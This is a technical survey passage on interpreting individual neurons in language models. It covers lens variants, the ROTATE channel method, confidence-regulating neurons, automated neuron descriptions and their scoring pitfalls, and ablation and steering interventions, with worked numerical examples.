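*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes one attempt to fix the early layers by changing how the Jacobian is computed, because errors are suspected to build up as the calculation works backwards from the last layer. The new calculation uses rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing credit for a network's output among its parts.

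The R-lens changes the ordinary gradient calculation in three ways, without changing the model's output. First, it replaces the slope of SiLU in a gated neuron with SiLU(z)/z, a factor between 0 and 1 that it holds fixed. At SiLU's minimum, near z = −1.28, the slope is zero, so an ordinary Jacobian treats the gate as having no influence, although the neuron may be writing to the stream. The factor at this point is 0.22. Second, the R-lens halves the credit that passes through the gate and up readings. Ordinary gradients count the neuron's contribution twice, because raising both readings by 1% raises their product by about 2%. Third, the R-lens treats the divisor in each layer's normalisation as a constant.

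Each lens was tested on whether its top ten tokens included an intermediate concept that the prompt left unstated. For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens gave "Japan" at layer 2, on the word "sushi", while the J-lens gave it only at layer 14. For a question about Michael Jordan's sport, "basketball" appeared at layer 4 with the R-lens and layer 20 with the J-lens. The advantage grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models. On most of the models, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction, which suggests that the earlier readings are real. These tests applied the lenses to the residual stream while the model processed a prompt, so they do not directly show that the R-lens is better at reading single write vectors.

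*The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) arranges the many other variants in a family tree. One of them, the tuned lens, also fits a matrix for each layer, but trains it to match the model's final output. The Anthropic researchers found that the tuned lens tends to show the answer early instead of showing the intermediate steps.

### Splitting a neuron into channels

All these lenses produce one ranked list per vector. If a neuron's write vector combines drinks, legal terms and Italian surnames, the list will mix these groups or show only the strongest one. Avrahamy and colleagues developed ROTATE to separate such groups using only the weights.

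The method relies on kurtosis, which measures how much a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. It is calculated by taking each number's distance from the mean in standard deviations, raising it to the fourth power, and averaging the results. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If 10 tokens out of 1,000 score 10 and the rest score 0, the kurtosis is about 98. Earlier work had found neurons that promote a single clear concept. In Llama-2-7B, the typical neuron of this kind had a higher kurtosis over the vocabulary than 90% of random neurons from the same layers. In OLMo-7B, the figure was 95%.

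ROTATE therefore looks for directions v that are close to the neuron's weight vector w but have a higher kurtosis. It rotates w (strictly speaking, it reflects it) to make the following quantity as small as possible:

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first term rewards scores that concentrate on a few tokens. The second penalises moving away from w, since otherwise the search could settle on a clear concept in the vocabulary that is unrelated to the neuron. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. The result of the search is called a vocabulary channel. The method then hides the tokens that stood out in that channel and searches again, 50 times for each vector. A simpler approach, which takes the top tokens of w, hides them and repeats, did no better than chance.

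To test the channels, the researchers took 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. A language model described each channel of the gate vector and wrote texts that did and did not fit the description. A channel counted as faithful if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others. To measure completeness, the researchers gave another model a text that activated the neuron and had it pick the matching channel's description from five, so guessing would score 0.20. The comparison method represents the neuron by the sparse autoencoder features most aligned with its weights. The table gives the better of its two versions in each case.

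| Model and layer | Faithfulness, ROTATE | Faithfulness, SAE features | Completeness, ROTATE | Completeness, SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Gemma, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

ROTATE performs best throughout, but in Gemma more than half the channels fail the faithfulness test. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the autoencoders, which were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to decompose neurons. ROTATE finds the channels without using any text, but their descriptions draw on each channel's top examples from a set of 2 million tokens.

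Removing channels provides stronger evidence. Subtracting a channel from the gate vector reduced the neuron's activation almost to zero on texts that matched that channel and barely changed it on others. For write vectors, the researchers inserted the vector into a prompt that gets the model to repeat its input, then counted the words in the output. Removing a channel cut the frequency of its own tokens by 87 to 90%, while removing a different channel from the same neuron raised that frequency by 14 to 24% on average, with wide variation. These results suggest that a neuron's channels are largely separate.

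Merging the descriptions of a neuron's channels can also improve the description of the whole neuron. The researchers compared merged descriptions with ones based on top-activating examples. On texts ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, a judging model preferred the merged description to the strongest published alternative 63 to 69% of the time. On the most extreme texts, the merged description was nearly tied with a method that combines top examples and top tokens. This fits the known bias of top examples towards extreme cases.

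### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some neurons in the last layer have long write vectors that barely favour any token over another. Training usually penalises large weights, so it is odd for these vectors to be long when they appear to do nothing. Gurnee and colleagues named these neurons entropy neurons and suspected that they control how spread out the model's predictions are. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they do this.

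The normalisation step just before the output matrix explains this. It divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. In the three-token model, suppose the final stream is (1, 1, 0), and a last-layer neuron adds 2 to the third entry. No token's row uses that entry, so the logit lens gives the neuron a score of zero for every token. But the neuron has made the stream larger, so the normalisation step divides every entry by a larger number. The calculation below divides by the root mean square of the entries, as Llama models do.

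| | Divisor | coffee | tea | law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream (1, 1, 0) | 0.82 | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| Stream (1, 1, 2) | 1.41 | 62% | 31% | 7% |

The order of the tokens is the same, but the model is less sure of its first choice.

Of the 768 directions that GPT-2 small's output matrix reads, about a dozen have almost no effect on its output, and entropy neurons write almost entirely into those. To test whether these neurons act through the normalisation's divisor, Stolfo and colleagues set a neuron's activation to its average and measured how much the model's prediction error changed, then repeated this with the divisor held fixed. For 100 random neurons, the two results were about the same. For six entropy neurons, fixing the divisor removed much of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They also found entropy neurons in Llama 2 7B and several other models.

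The strongest neuron of this kind in GPT-2 small appears to hedge the model's predictions. It makes correct predictions slightly worse and confident mistakes less severe. When researchers repeated a 100-token passage, the model became very confident the second time, and the neuron's activation changed substantially. Holding the activation down to its average from the first pass reduced the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, by up to 70%.

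A list of top tokens would miss all this, but one can still find these neurons from their weights by looking for write vectors that are long and lie mostly in directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero. This check makes sense only near the end of the network, because the early neuron in the Jacobian lens example also had zero scores and yet promoted drinks.

A second type, token frequency neurons, regulates confidence by directly raising or lowering each token's logit according to how common the token is. Increasing the activation of one such neuron in the last layer of Pythia-410M promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. This brings the model's predictions closer to the token frequencies in the training text, because the model on average gives common tokens more probability than those frequencies justify. Someone who saw only the list of tokens the neuron affects might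 think it makes the model favour obscure words.

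## Writing and scoring descriptions of neurons automatically

Someone still has to read a neuron's top examples or promoted tokens, so since 2023 researchers have used other language models to write a short description of each neuron. Plausible descriptions are easy to produce but hard to verify, so much of the work has gone into scoring them.

### Explain, simulate, score

The standard method comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023). They described the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and used GPT-4 both as the explainer, which writes descriptions, and as the simulator, which tests them. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarise the procedure, which has four steps for each neuron:

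1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and keep the 20 excerpts that activate the neuron most.
2. Show the explainer these excerpts, with the neuron's activation next to each token on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask what the neuron responds to.
3. Give the simulator the description and an excerpt without activations, and ask it to predict the activation on each token. The simulator assigns a probability to each whole number from 0 to 10, and the prediction is the average of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities.
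4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

If the actual activations are a₁, a₂, … with mean ā, and the predictions are p₁, p₂, … with mean p̄, the score is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²)

Suppose the description is "days of the week" and the excerpt is "Monday mornings are always quiet", with one token per word.

| Token | Actual | Predicted | Actual minus mean (3) | Predicted minus mean (2) | Product |
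|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 49 |
| mornings | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| are | 0 | 0 | −3 | −2 | 6 |
| always | 0 | 0 | −3 | −2 | 6 |
| quiet | 3 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The products add up to 62. The squared differences add up to 68 for the actual activations and 62 for the predictions. The square root of 68 × 62 is about 64.9, so the score is 62 / 64.9, or about 0.95. The simulator missed the activation on "quiet", but this lowered the score only slightly because it got the peak right. Doubling all the predictions, or adding 1 to each, would not change the score.

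In the study, each score used the tokens of ten excerpts, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. This mixture is called top-and-random sampling. Neurons fire rarely, so ten random excerpts might contain no strong activation.

Bills and colleagues also proposed a more direct test, called ablation scoring. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measures how much GPT-2 XL's output probabilities change. It then repeats the measurement with the neuron's average activation in place of the predictions.

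ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with average activation)

The measure of change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. A description scores 1 if the predictions can replace the neuron perfectly, and 0 if they do no better than a constant. This test takes a lot of computation, so the study mostly used the correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute. Human judges also tended to prefer the descriptions with higher correlations.

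### The results for GPT-2 XL

Most scores were low. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives an average of 0.151, and *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons* reports that 5,203 of the 307,200 neurons (1.7%) scored above 0.7. OpenAI counted over 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 but said that most of them were not very interesting. GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those written by people. Although the method was meant to scale, scores also fell in deeper layers and in larger subject models.

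A low score can mean that the neuron has no short description, that the explainer missed it, or that the simulator could not predict activations from it. One experiment helps to distinguish these causes. The researchers searched layer 10 for directions, or weighted combinations of neurons, that were easy to describe. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it and predict its activations, adjusted the direction to fit the predictions better, and repeated these steps. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. GPT-4 could therefore describe and simulate some directions well, so its limitations do not explain all the low scores. But because the search optimised the score, the result does not show that GPT-2 XL uses these directions.

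### Training the explainer and the simulator

In October 2024 the interpretability organisation Transluce released descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate descriptions for positive and negative activations. Choi and colleagues kept the explain, simulate and score loop but changed the models that carry it out.

Their simulator is a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that they trained to output an activation for each token directly. It takes much less compute to run than a large model with a long prompt, which made it practical to write many descriptions of each neuron and keep the best. For example, of five candidate descriptions for one neuron in the last layer, two were about technical terms, one was about capital letters, and one was about mentions of stability or reliability. These four scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth listed word fragments such as "ab",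 "stab" and "LAB", and scored 0.86.

The best score rises with the number of candidates, but by less and less, following a power law. To get more from each candidate, the researchers also trained the explainer, GPT-4o-mini. They had it write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, then trained it on the highest-scoring ones. The best of 50 descriptions from the trained explainer scored as well as the best of 150 from the original. For the public database, the trained explainer wrote 25 candidates for each pole. The whole job cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

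Some obvious refinements made the descriptions worse. Scores fell when the prompt asked the explainer to reason step by step or included more worked examples, possibly because the candidates became less varied. Listing an activation next to every token, as OpenAI had done, also gave lower scores than just marking the tokens with high activations.

The researchers also compared the descriptions with human ones. Four experts tried the task, and the one who scored consistently higher then described 100 random neurons. This expert could see the simulator's scores and revise, and spent 3.6 minutes on each neuron, writing about three descriptions. The researchers repeated the comparison with an untrained simulator because the trained one might favour the style of description it had learned from.

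| Simulator | Automatic descriptions | Human descriptions | Neurons where automatic scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The automatic method does at least as well as an expert given a few minutes, at a tiny fraction of the cost. It had 25 attempts per neuron and the expert had about three, so the comparison does not show that it would beat a more patient person.

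The table also shows that scores depend heavily on the simulator, since the same descriptions averaged 0.61 with one and 0.38 with the other. The rise from an average of 0.151 in 2023 to 0.61 in 2024 therefore doesn't show that descriptions became four times as good. The subject model and the texts were different too, and Transluce used 20 top excerpts for every 5 random ones. Choi and colleagues also warn that a trained simulator could learn to exploit wording that means little to a human reader.

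Like OpenAI's, these descriptions mainly cover a neuron's strongest activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) found that in image models, a neuron's effect on the output is spread fairly evenly over all inputs. If the same is true of language models, even a perfect description of the excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly would leave out most of what it does.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

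Transluce's researchers found "bible" neurons that also fired on text unrelated to the Bible. A single phrase describing such a neuron will either omit some of what it responds to or be too vague to predict when it fires. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead writes a separate description for each condition that makes a neuron fire. It divides the work between several agents (language models with different instructions) and a clustering step.

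The first agent reads the top excerpts and writes several long explanations, including every pattern it finds. A second agent splits these explanations into sentences that each state one condition. The clustering step turns the sentences into vectors, groups similar ones, and keeps the most central sentence of each group. A third agent then rewrites each remaining sentence in up to five rounds. In each round, it receives the earlier versions with their scores and proposes eight new ones, and the system keeps the best. GPT-4o is the model for all three agents, and the simulator is a trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as in Transluce's work.

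For a neuron in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, the first agent wrote three explanations, one about words such as "Calculate" and two about programming code. These became 16 sentences and then six descriptions. One is about plus signs that mark added lines in a record of code changes, and another is about the "#" that starts a comment in Python. Two more, about faulty code and unfinished code, are hard to tell apart. None of the six is about calculation, although two of the 16 sentences were.

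The researchers tested four layers in each of three models, using the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer.

| Model | Descriptions per neuron | Score without rewriting | Score with rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

Rewriting raises scores by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. Choosing the best of up to 40 extra candidates should produce some of this gain even if the agent learned nothing from the earlier scores. More importantly, both columns come from NeuronScope itself. *NeuronScope* compares its descriptions with single ones made by Transluce's method only by printing a few examples side by side, without scores. The gain from splitting a neuron's description into several is therefore still unknown.

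One of the printed examples supports the single description, which is that a neuron responds to certain American towns, among them Corvallis, Fort Collins, Rolla and Stillwater, often near the mention of a university. All the towns it lists have a university. NeuronScope gives three descriptions of the same neuron: the token "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and any town in the world. These differ in how general they are rather than identifying separate meanings.

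Goodfire has also used agents to write neuron descriptions, and a system called ADAG describes groups of neurons instead of single ones.

### Testing descriptions on new sentences

The main objection to automatic descriptions is that even those with high scores are often wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) counted about 1,700 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, and tested the descriptions of 300 of them, picked at random.

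For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it, and the researchers put each one in a sentence. In a manual check, over 95% of the sentences were valid. If the neuron did not fire on the word or phrase, the researchers counted a false positive. They also collected passages where the neuron did fire, and counted a false negative if GPT-3.5 judged that the token it fired on did not fit the description.

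Precision is the share of fitting words on which the neuron fires, and it averaged 0.64. Recall is the share of the neuron's activations that the description covers, and it averaged 0.50. The usual way to combine the two is the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which averaged 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored zero, so the real ones do contain information, but they miss half of the activations and wrongly predict many others. One neuron with the description "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

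Among these 300 neurons, the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's score, so neurons that GPT-4 scored at 0.95 were no better described than those it scored at 0.8. Because the test left out every neuron below 0.8, it does not show whether GPT-4's score is useful over its full range. The test also counts any activation above zero as firing, so a faint response to an unrelated word lowers a description's recall as much as a strong one.

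Some descriptions are too vague to be right or wrong. More than 30% of those in OpenAI's dataset contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". The related items could be all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. Huang and colleagues suggest that a more formal language, such as a programming language, might work better.

They also tested whether the neurons affect the model's behaviour in the way their descriptions suggest. Suppose some neurons carry the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is". Replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. They made similar swaps in tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. In each layer, they chose the neurons whose descriptions best matched the concept being tested, and compared them with random neurons and with neurons whose activations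 tracked that concept in the test prompts.

Choosing neurons by their descriptions worked no better than choosing them at random on most tasks, except for numbers, where it worked somewhat better. Choosing them by their activations worked far better on every task. In the first layer, swapping the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept had about 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. No single neuron changed the answer by itself on any task.

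This is strong evidence against using these descriptions to decide which neurons to edit, but weaker evidence that the descriptions are false, because they describe only when a neuron fires. A neuron could respond to years without affecting the model's output on this prompt, or it could be one of hundreds that together represent the year.

### How a wrong description gets a high score

If the neuron in the worked example responds to "Monday" but to no other day, the description "days of the week" is wrong but still scores 0.95. On a second excerpt, "Friday evenings are usually loud", the simulator again predicts 9, 1, 0, 0 and 0, but the neuron's activation is zero on every token. The score over all ten tokens drops to 0.59.

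Top-and-random sampling rarely includes an excerpt that fits the description but does not activate the neuron. The top excerpts all activate it, and a random excerpt is unlikely to fit the description. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". If a share q of texts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of five random excerpts does is 1 − (1 − q)⁵, or about 5q when q is small. If one text in 1,000 contains it, the error will go unnoticed 99.5% of the time.

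Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) confirmed in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that the problem lies in the sampling, not the correlation. They started with labels showing which inputs fit the correct description of a unit, then added false labels at random until twice as many inputs were labelled. This imitates a description that is too broad, so a sound score should fall. The correlation fell for 99.9% of units when they calculated it on a uniform sample of inputs, but for only 60% when they used top-and-random sampling. Only five of the 18 scoring methods they tested, including correlation on uniform samples and the F1 score, passed both this test and a matching one for descriptions that are too narrow.

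Top-and-random sampling has another effect, which Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, measured on 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons. A simulator can score well by recognising which excerpts are the top ones, even if it has no idea which tokens in them activate the neuron. Chen splits the score into two parts:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation between actual and predicted activations within excerpts, computed after subtracting each excerpt's average, and r_b is the correlation between the excerpts' actual and predicted averages. The quantity η² is the share of the variation in the actual activations that comes from differences between excerpts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions.

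GPT-4's simulator scored 0.160 on average on these neurons. Predicting 1 for every token in the five top excerpts and 0 for all other tokens, without using any description, scored 0.227 on average. GPT-4 was not told which excerpts were the top ones, so it could not have used this method. But the comparison shows that a score of 0.2 is no evidence that a description picks out the right tokens. The descriptions do contain some information about their neurons. With another simulator, a commercial model called Jev, the average score was 0.197 with the real descriptions and 0.017 when Chen shuffled them between neurons.

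### Cheaper and broader tests

Many later methods simplify the task by predicting only whether the unit fires, rather than its exact activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced five methods, mainly for the features of sparse autoencoders.

| Method | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Detection | Whether a language model can use the description to tell which excerpts activate the unit |
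| Fuzzing | Whether a language model can tell if the marked tokens in an excerpt are the ones that activate the unit |
| Surprisal | Whether the description makes activating excerpts easier to predict, compared with other excerpts |
| Embedding | Whether the description's vector is closer to the vectors of activating excerpts |
| Intervention scoring | Whether text written while the unit is artificially changed makes the description easier to predict |

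*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that detection and a switch to open models together cut the cost of scoring about 150-fold. Researchers can therefore test a description on many more excerpts, including some with weaker activations. The lower cost does not by itself solve the "2001" problem, because if the excerpts that don't activate the unit are random, few will contain a near miss.

Fuzzing tests can also contain shortcuts. Chen examined tests that Neuronpedia had stored for autoencoder features in GPT-2 small, and found that excerpts with wrongly marked tokens usually had more marks than the others. A rule based only on the number of marks, set using how many the wrong excerpts had, was 96.9% accurate, while the language models that read the descriptions were 83.8% accurate. When Chen evened out the number of marks, the rule's accuracy fell to chance, but that of the one language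 model retested barely changed, so that model had apparently not been using the shortcut. Chen also found no evidence that the shortcut had distorted rankings of features.

Huang and colleagues wrote new sentences to fit the description, which is a better way to catch descriptions that are too broad. But Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this test alone misses descriptions that are too narrow. If a neuron responds to both dogs and cats, every sentence about dogs will activate it, so the description "dogs" will pass. Evaluators also need to start from the neuron's activations and check how many of them the description covers.

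*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tested descriptions of 2,560 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each description, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation. Transluce's descriptions passed 89.8% of the time, compared with 85.6% for simpler descriptions based on top examples and 71.2% for descriptions based only on the tokens that the logit lens gives for the write vector. The test is lenient, since guessing would pass about half the time, and the description "days of the week" could pass the test for the "Monday" neuron if just one of the five sentences mentioned Monday.

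A second test checked how the neuron affects the model's output. The researchers held the neuron's activation at a high value while the model continued prompts such as "I think". They then gave a judging model these texts and two sets made with other neurons, and asked it to pick the set that matched the description. Descriptions based on promoted tokens did better on this test than those based on top examples, including Transluce's, which reversed the ranking from the first test. Using both sources generally gave the best results across the two tests. For example, one neuron responds to text about competition in business and promotes words about war. Describing only one of these behaviors would be misleading, but together they suggest that the neuron helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

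## Changing a neuron and watching the output

To test whether a neuron affects a model's output, researchers change its activation, let the model continue, and compare the new output with the original. A record of activations cannot show this, because a neuron can fire on names of weekdays without the rest of the model using its output. A write vector that promotes "Monday" is not enough evidence either, because a later block may cancel its contribution.

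Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, recorded activations in Llama-3.1-8B and found 4,157 neurons, 0.9% of the total, that tended to be more active the more a passage resembled a story. They then ablated these neurons and measured how much worse the model became at predicting passages that people had rated as more or less story-like. The damage grew with the rating, with a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.01 for random sets of the same size. The model therefore uses this set of neurons more for stories than for other text, though the test does not show which of the 4,157 matter.

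### Five ways to change a neuron

Let a be the neuron's activation on a prompt x, w its write vector, and h the residual stream.

| Intervention | Change | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | a becomes 0 | What does the model do if the neuron adds nothing? |
| Mean ablation | a becomes its average over a set of texts | What depends on how the neuron varies across those texts? |
| Swapping | a becomes a(x′), its activation on another prompt x′ | What depends on the neuron's response to the difference between the prompts? |
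| Scaling | a becomes αa | What if the neuron responded more or less strongly? |
| Adding the write vector | h becomes h + cw | What does the neuron's output cause, whatever makes the neuron fire? |

Zero ablation, mean ablation and swapping can give very different results for the same neuron. Suppose a last-layer neuron's write vector raises the score of "Monday" by 1 per unit of activation, and the neuron's activation is 2 on the current prompt, 1.5 on average, and −1 on another prompt. Ignoring the final normalisation, zero ablation lowers the score of "Monday" by 2, mean ablation lowers it by 0.5, and swapping in the activation from the other prompt lowers it by 3.

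Mean ablation also depends on which texts are used to compute the average. If they are all about weekdays, the average includes whatever the neuron always contributes to text about weekdays, so the ablation leaves that in place. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that both mean ablation and swapping delete only the information that varies across the dataset. Deleting only that information is useful for isolating a narrow task without disturbing the model's general grammar.

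Swapping, also known as activation patching, gives the researcher the most control. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. A researcher can find the components that handle the landmark by swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in", or those that handle the language by swapping in activations from an Italian version of the prompt.

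The direction of the swap matters too, because one direction tests whether a component is necessary and the other tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a neuron that makes the model write "Prize" after "Nobel Peace", helped by an attention head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". Running the model on "Nobel Peace" with the neuron's activation from random words makes "Prize" disappear, so the neuron is necessary. Running it on random words with the neuron's activation from "Nobel Peace" makes "Prize" appear, so the neuron is also sufficient. The attention head is necessary but not sufficient, because the neuron also needs the word "Peace".

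*CANS* (2026) scales each neuron by a factor α, where 1 leaves the neuron unchanged and 0 is the same as zero ablation. Arora and colleagues used factors from 0 to 2 on a neuron that helps the model name state capitals. Scaling has little effect where the neuron's activation is near zero, and a factor above 1 strengthens both poles of a gated neuron at once.

Adding the write vector works even where the neuron is inactive, and it always pushes towards the same pole. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) does this by adding a constant to one neuron's activation at every token of the prompt and the reply. In most models, this is the same as adding that multiple of the write vector to the residual stream. Gemma 2 and 3 are exceptions because they normalise the MLP block's output before adding it to the stream, which limits how far a single neuron can move the stream.

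### Measuring the effect

The simplest measure of an effect is the change in a token's probability. Researchers also use the logit difference, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions before and after the change. If P(t) is the intact model's probability for token t and Q(t) is the changed model's, then

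KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t))

with the sum over all tokens. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose a model has three tokens to choose from. Neuron A adds 1 to the score of "Monday" and subtracts 0.5 from the score of "Friday". Neuron B adds 1 to both. The table shows the effect of ablating each neuron by setting its activation to zero.

| | Monday | Friday | Sunday | Monday's score minus Friday's | KL from intact model |
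|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Without neuron A | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.15 | −0.25 | 0.22 |
| Without neuron B | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 1.25 | 0.06 |

For neuron A, the KL divergence is 0.22 using natural logarithms, the sum of 0.44 for "Monday", −0.18 for "Friday" and −0.04 for "Sunday". Exchanging P and Q gives 0.24, so authors need to state which order they used.

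The logit difference misses neuron B entirely. That is useful for studying how the model chooses between Monday and Friday, but a drawback for testing whether the neuron does anything. Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust the logit difference most, partly because the contributions of different components to it roughly add up. Contributions to a probability do not, since adding 2 to a token's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference can also mislead, because an intervention that damages the model indiscriminately may lower the wrong answer's score and look like an improvement. KL divergence counts every change in the output, including changes unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at several of these measures, since they all take little compute.

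### Pushing the model into unfamiliar states

An intervention can produce combinations of activations that no text would produce. The model was not trained on such states, so its output may reflect how unusual the state is more than what the neuron does. Zero ablation may well have this problem because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. A gated neuron's activation is often close to zero because its gate is closed, but it may never be close to zero on the kind of text under study.

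Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing an activation can do harm. Deletion removes information the model needs, while spoofing inserts false information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or receives contradictory signals. To reduce spoofing, they replace the activation with the constant that does the least damage on average. This constant contains no information about the individual prompt. If another method also removes all such information but does more damage, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

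They tested this on GPT-2 small, using sentences that the model should complete with the right person's name. For the median component (an attention head or a whole MLP block), replacing the output with the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as swapping in an activation from a random prompt, and 33% as much as mean ablation. Almost nine tenths of the typical effect of zero ablation was therefore an artefact, though the share may well differ for single neurons.

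Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show how zero ablation can even strengthen the signal it is meant to remove. They used pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the fact asserted. If a neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, replacing it with a value v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), where m = (a + a′) / 2.

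A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the difference between the true and false statements, and a dose of −1 replaces the activation with the one from the other statement in the pair. If the activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, setting the activation to zero is a dose of −2 for the true statement, which goes further than a swap. For the false statement it is a dose of +2, which doubles the neuron's signal that the statement is false. Mean ablation is close to a dose of 0 on average, but not for every pair.

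Using full swaps, Ahmad and colleagues found that one or two neurons strongly influence whether a model answers "true" or "false". In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, swapping a single neuron in layer 18 reduced the gap between the right and wrong answers' scores, summed over both statements, from 7.78 to 3.67, a drop of 53%. Swapping pairs of neurons in three other models produced drops of 54 to 57%. The researchers conclude that these neurons carry more than half of the effect. But a swap both removes the neuron's evidence for the right answer and adds evidence for the wrong one. If these effects simply add together, removing the evidence alone would reduce the gap by about half as much, or roughly a quarter.

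Steering raises a similar problem, because the push has to be large enough to change the output and small enough to leave it coherent. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, describes this geometrically. Later blocks normalise the stream before reading it, so what matters is how far the push turns the stream, not how long it makes it. A neuron's write vector is usually almost perpendicular to the stream. If the added vector is g times as long as the stream, the cosine of the angle between the new stream and the write vector is

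g / √(1 + g²)

At g = 1, the push turns the stream by 45 degrees. Measurements on six architectures matched the formula to two decimal places.

One neuron in Qwen3-4B made the model answer English prompts in Chinese, and one in Llama-3.1-8B made it multiply instead of add. These switches needed a push about a third as long as the stream (a cosine of about 0.3). In Qwen and Llama models, the output typically collapsed into repetition or nonsense when the push was 1.4 to 1.7 times as long as the stream. In Gemma models, it collapsed at 0.31 times, which leaves almost no room for steering. Liu also tried to predict which of 15 further neurons could control a behaviour without a collapse. The predictions were right for 11, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right for 10.

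### Pushing every neuron in one model

In October 2026, the Neuron Persona Library applied this kind of push to all 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B, one at a time and in both directions, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. With r as the median length of the residual stream after the neuron's layer, the push is

h becomes h ± α (r / ‖w‖) w

where ‖w‖ is the length of the write vector. Dividing by this length makes the added vector α times as long as a typical stream, whichever neuron it comes from. The strength α starts at 1.25, which turns the stream by about 51 degrees if the two are perpendicular. If the reply is incoherent, the procedure tries 1, then 0.75, then 0.5, and keeps the strongest coherent reply. More than half of the 1.9 million replies were such retries.

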